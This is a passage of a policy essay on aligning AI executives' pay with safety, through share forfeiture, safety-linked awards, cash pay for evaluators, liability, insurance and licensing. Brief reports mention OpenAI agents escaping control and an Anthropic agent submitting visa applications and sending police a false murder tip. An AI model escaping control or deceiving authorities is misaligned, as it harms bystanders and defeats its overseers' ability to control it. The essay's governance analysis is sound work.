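Forfeiture would add nothing in the $5 trillion example, because the disaster would make the shares worthless anyway, but it could make a large difference when the company survives. Suppose a launch could cause $200 billion of harm that victims can't trace to the company, so the share price doesn't fall. The executive receives about 1.8% of any gain in the company's value, so she weighs the risk correctly if she forfeits shares worth about 1.8% of the harm, or $3.6 billion. The highest chance of harm worth accepting is then about 35% both for her and for everyone combined. Since she has $20 billion in shares, forfeiture could in principle align her with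 the public for any harm up to $1.1 trillion, the value of the whole company.

A board can usually cancel only shares that haven't vested. Even if none of the $384 million in RSUs that Anthropic has promised each of the Amodeis had vested, losing them all would be a large enough penalty only for harms up to about $21 billion. Future awards could carry longer conditions, but the market for staff is moving toward shorter ones. OpenAI dropped its rule that employees had to stay a year before receiving any shares, a change Carta attributes partly to competition for research talent.

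The EU's code of practice for AI developers could be a starting point for defining an incident. Companies that sign it must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and describe the harm, the model's involvement and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). But the companies write these reports themselves, and executives who could lose billions over a report would have good reason to blame somebody else. A regulator, court or independent panel would therefore have to make the final decision.

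Executives could also hide the incident. WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that independent researchers have found further cases of OpenAI's agents escaping control and say the company knew about them and kept quiet. A harsher penalty for concealment would help. If the executive loses $3.6 billion for an incident she reports and all $20 billion for one she hides, hiding it pays only when the chance of discovery is below 18%. But if the incident itself costs her all $20 billion, she has no pay left to lose for concealing it.

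Management could also abuse the power to cancel shares. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit paperwork let it threaten to cancel shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. The Hindu's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman apologises for employee exit conditions* reports that Altman said OpenAI had never carried out the threat and was removing the provision. A forfeiture scheme would need to protect anyone who reports a problem, or employees might fear losing their savings if they speak up.

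### Shares that depend on safety results

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* proposes giving executives and employees performance share units, which pay out in shares after about three years. They would receive more shares if the company met safety goals and avoided accidents, and fewer if it didn't. The board could judge the results, but a board that has lost interest in safety could easily manipulate the measures, so the chapter recommends an outside referee modelled on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also notes that three years is too short for dangers that may take decades to appear.

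Paying the safety award in shares creates another problem, because a successful launch then raises the award's value too. Suppose an employee has $2 million in ordinary shares and a $500,000 safety award in shares. If a successful launch raises the value of both by 10% and a disaster destroys both, the highest chance of disaster she would accept is 9.1%, the same as without the award. If the award were in cash that she would lose after a disaster, that limit would fall to 7.4%. The same cash award would make no noticeable difference to a founder with $20 billion.

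Companies that mention AI in their pay plans mostly reward executives for using it. Pearl Meyer's *AI in Incentive Plans* reviewed about 2,500 annual pay disclosures filed by American companies in 2026 and found 58 that included AI in executives' incentives. These incentives were meant to promote AI adoption, efficiency or better business results. One industrial company replaced an ESG target with one for using AI. Most of these companies are AI customers rather than developers, so the survey offers little evidence of what a developer's safety award would look like.

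A developer's board could tie executives' pay to the number of incidents, but that number depends on how hard the company looks. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to submit American visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, writes that the company apparently discovered this only months later, while searching old records of its agents' activity. If executives lost $1 million for each incident found, and a full search would find ten, searching only half the records would save them about $5 million. A better measure would penalise incidents that outsiders discover and the company missed or concealed, but not those it promptly reports.

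Outside audits are harder to manipulate if the auditors have enough access. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, with passes and company laptops. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that the companies would still control this arrangement until they settled and published the measures they were committing to, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. If pay depended on an audit, executives could have a lot of money riding on the choice of auditor. A company that can replace its auditor can look for a more lenient one, so a regulator should choose the auditor and decide which records the auditor sees.

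Tying executives' pay to the results of tests for dangerous abilities would create a similar temptation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that developers' safety policies call for evaluations that bring out everything a model can do. If executives earned more when testers found nothing dangerous, they would gain from giving the testers less time or weaker tools. The board could instead pay testers for finding flaws that an earlier team had missed, but the company would then need someone other than the testers to judge how serious those flaws were.

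Executives may also be able to change the goals. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic removed a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced its safety measures. It replaced its firm commitments with public goals on which it would grade itself. Flexible goals are a poor basis for pay because the same executives could influence the goals, the grades and their own reward. Such goals may still be sensible for other purposes, since the technology changes so quickly.

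### Cash for the people who judge the risk

A more modest proposal, which AI safety researchers have debated since 2024, is to pay the people who assess whether a model is safe entirely in cash. The researcher in the earlier example would no longer lose $100,000 by reporting a flaw. This would work even if no incident occurs. Paying 100 evaluators an extra $600,000 each in cash instead of shares would cost only $60 million a year, about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in late 2026.

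Critics reply that a warning is more convincing when giving it costs the evaluator a lot of money. Colleagues may also trust evaluators more if the evaluators have a financial stake in the company. Supporters answer that a company's response to a warning should depend on the evidence for it, not on how loyal the evaluator seems. Companies should work that way, but the critics have a point about how people behave. Paying evaluators in cash also doesn't protect them from losing their jobs or being passed over for promotion.

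It is unclear how much evaluators think about their shares. In *How should TurnTrout handle his DeepMind equity situation*, an online discussion about a safety researcher's shares in Google, an executive working on safety there wrote that he almost never considered the share price in his normal work, except when speaking in public, where a blunder could lower the price but even an excellent talk would hardly raise it. Others thought the shares would matter more if the researcher ever had to tell Congress that Google should close an AI project. Google's rules prevent the researcher from using options to cancel out his exposure, so the suggestions included selling shares as soon as he received them and promising any unusual gains to charity.

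The company could easily weaken the scheme because it decides who counts as an evaluator. It could pay its testers in cash but let people who own shares decide whether to release a model. Honest testing alone wouldn't solve the $5 trillion problem. If the evaluators raised their estimate of the risk from 3% to 5%, the executive would still go ahead, because 5% is below her limit of 9.1%. The proposal leaves founders' shares untouched, so it works best if someone without shares can stop the launch. A company could start with the directors on its safety committee. Anthropic's outside directors will receive most of their pay in RSUs, and replacing those with cash would cost very little.

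### Liability, insurance, directors and licences

Changes in the law could make some of these pay designs unnecessary. Strict liability would make AI developers pay for harm even if they had been careful. If this raised the chance of having to pay for a disaster from half to certainty, the executive's limit would fall from 16.7% to 9.1% without any change in her contract. For smaller harms that the company could pay for, she would already bear 1.8% of the loss as a shareholder, so cancelling her shares as well would punish her twice.

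But a company can't pay more in damages than it has. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* assumes that an AI company worth $800 billion would be bankrupt after paying $400 billion. Kahn adds that strict liability could discourage open-source AI and push developers to enter their customers' businesses.

Courts could make up for some of the shortfall by awarding higher damages for near misses. In the $5 trillion example, even a company that paid out its whole value would leave $3.9 trillion unpaid. If 100 smaller incidents usually preceded such a disaster, damages of $39 billion for each would make the company expect to pay the missing amount. A commenter on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* concedes that this deterrence fails if a disaster arrives without such warnings. Higher damages would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses, so this approach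 would need the mandatory incident reporting that LawAI has called for.

Compulsory insurance would, in theory, be a fuller solution. A fair premium for full cover of the $5 trillion harm would be $50 billion for each percentage point of risk. The company's expected gain would disappear once the risk reached about 2.2%, so even an executive who cared only about her shares would stop at the right point. No insurer could pay such a claim, but partial cover would still help because insurers gain by monitoring their customers and encouraging precautions, as LawAI explains. The insurer would have no reason to care about losses beyond its cover, so limits on executives' gains would still be useful for those losses.

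A proposal published in Lawfare would make AI developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that the company responsible can't pay, so victims could collect from several companies. The executive who caused the disaster would lose no more than before, but her rivals would have a reason to monitor her. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes this mutual monitoring as one of the aims. The monitoring might discourage some companies from racing, though they could also use safety as an excuse to obstruct a competitor.

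Independent directors are more a requirement for pay reform than an alternative to it, because someone has to set the terms and refuse to soften them later. Fan and Nguyen propose requiring AI start-ups to create a board committee for security and safety. Weiss doubts that outside directors can do much if founders, employees and investors control the talent, money and computing power. He also argues that a founder may recognise a technical danger that a well-meaning outsider would miss. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 sat on the board of a non-profit with no shareholders, but they still gave way when the company's employees threatened to leave.

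Licensing would reduce the need for pay reform most, because the government could refuse permission however much risk the executive was willing to accept. In 2026, Amodei proposed compulsory independent testing of the most advanced models, government power to block those that fail, and fines based on revenue, according to Leodex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models*. Regulators would still depend on companies for much of their information, so it would still be worth paying evaluators in cash and protecting people who report problems. Amodei has said he opposed detailed rules at an earlier stage because he thought they might impose pointless work and miss the most serious dangers.

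The United States had no such licence in October 2026. It had a 308-word voluntary accord, which David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called "no substitute for hard law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* (2026). A company's board can't make founders exchange some of their shares for savings that they would lose in a disaster, but a licensing law could require this as a condition of training the most powerful models. The law could also cover every developer in the country at once, which matters because in Polborn's model a single careful company achieves nothing by changing its executives' pay. A national law would still not reach foreign rivals.
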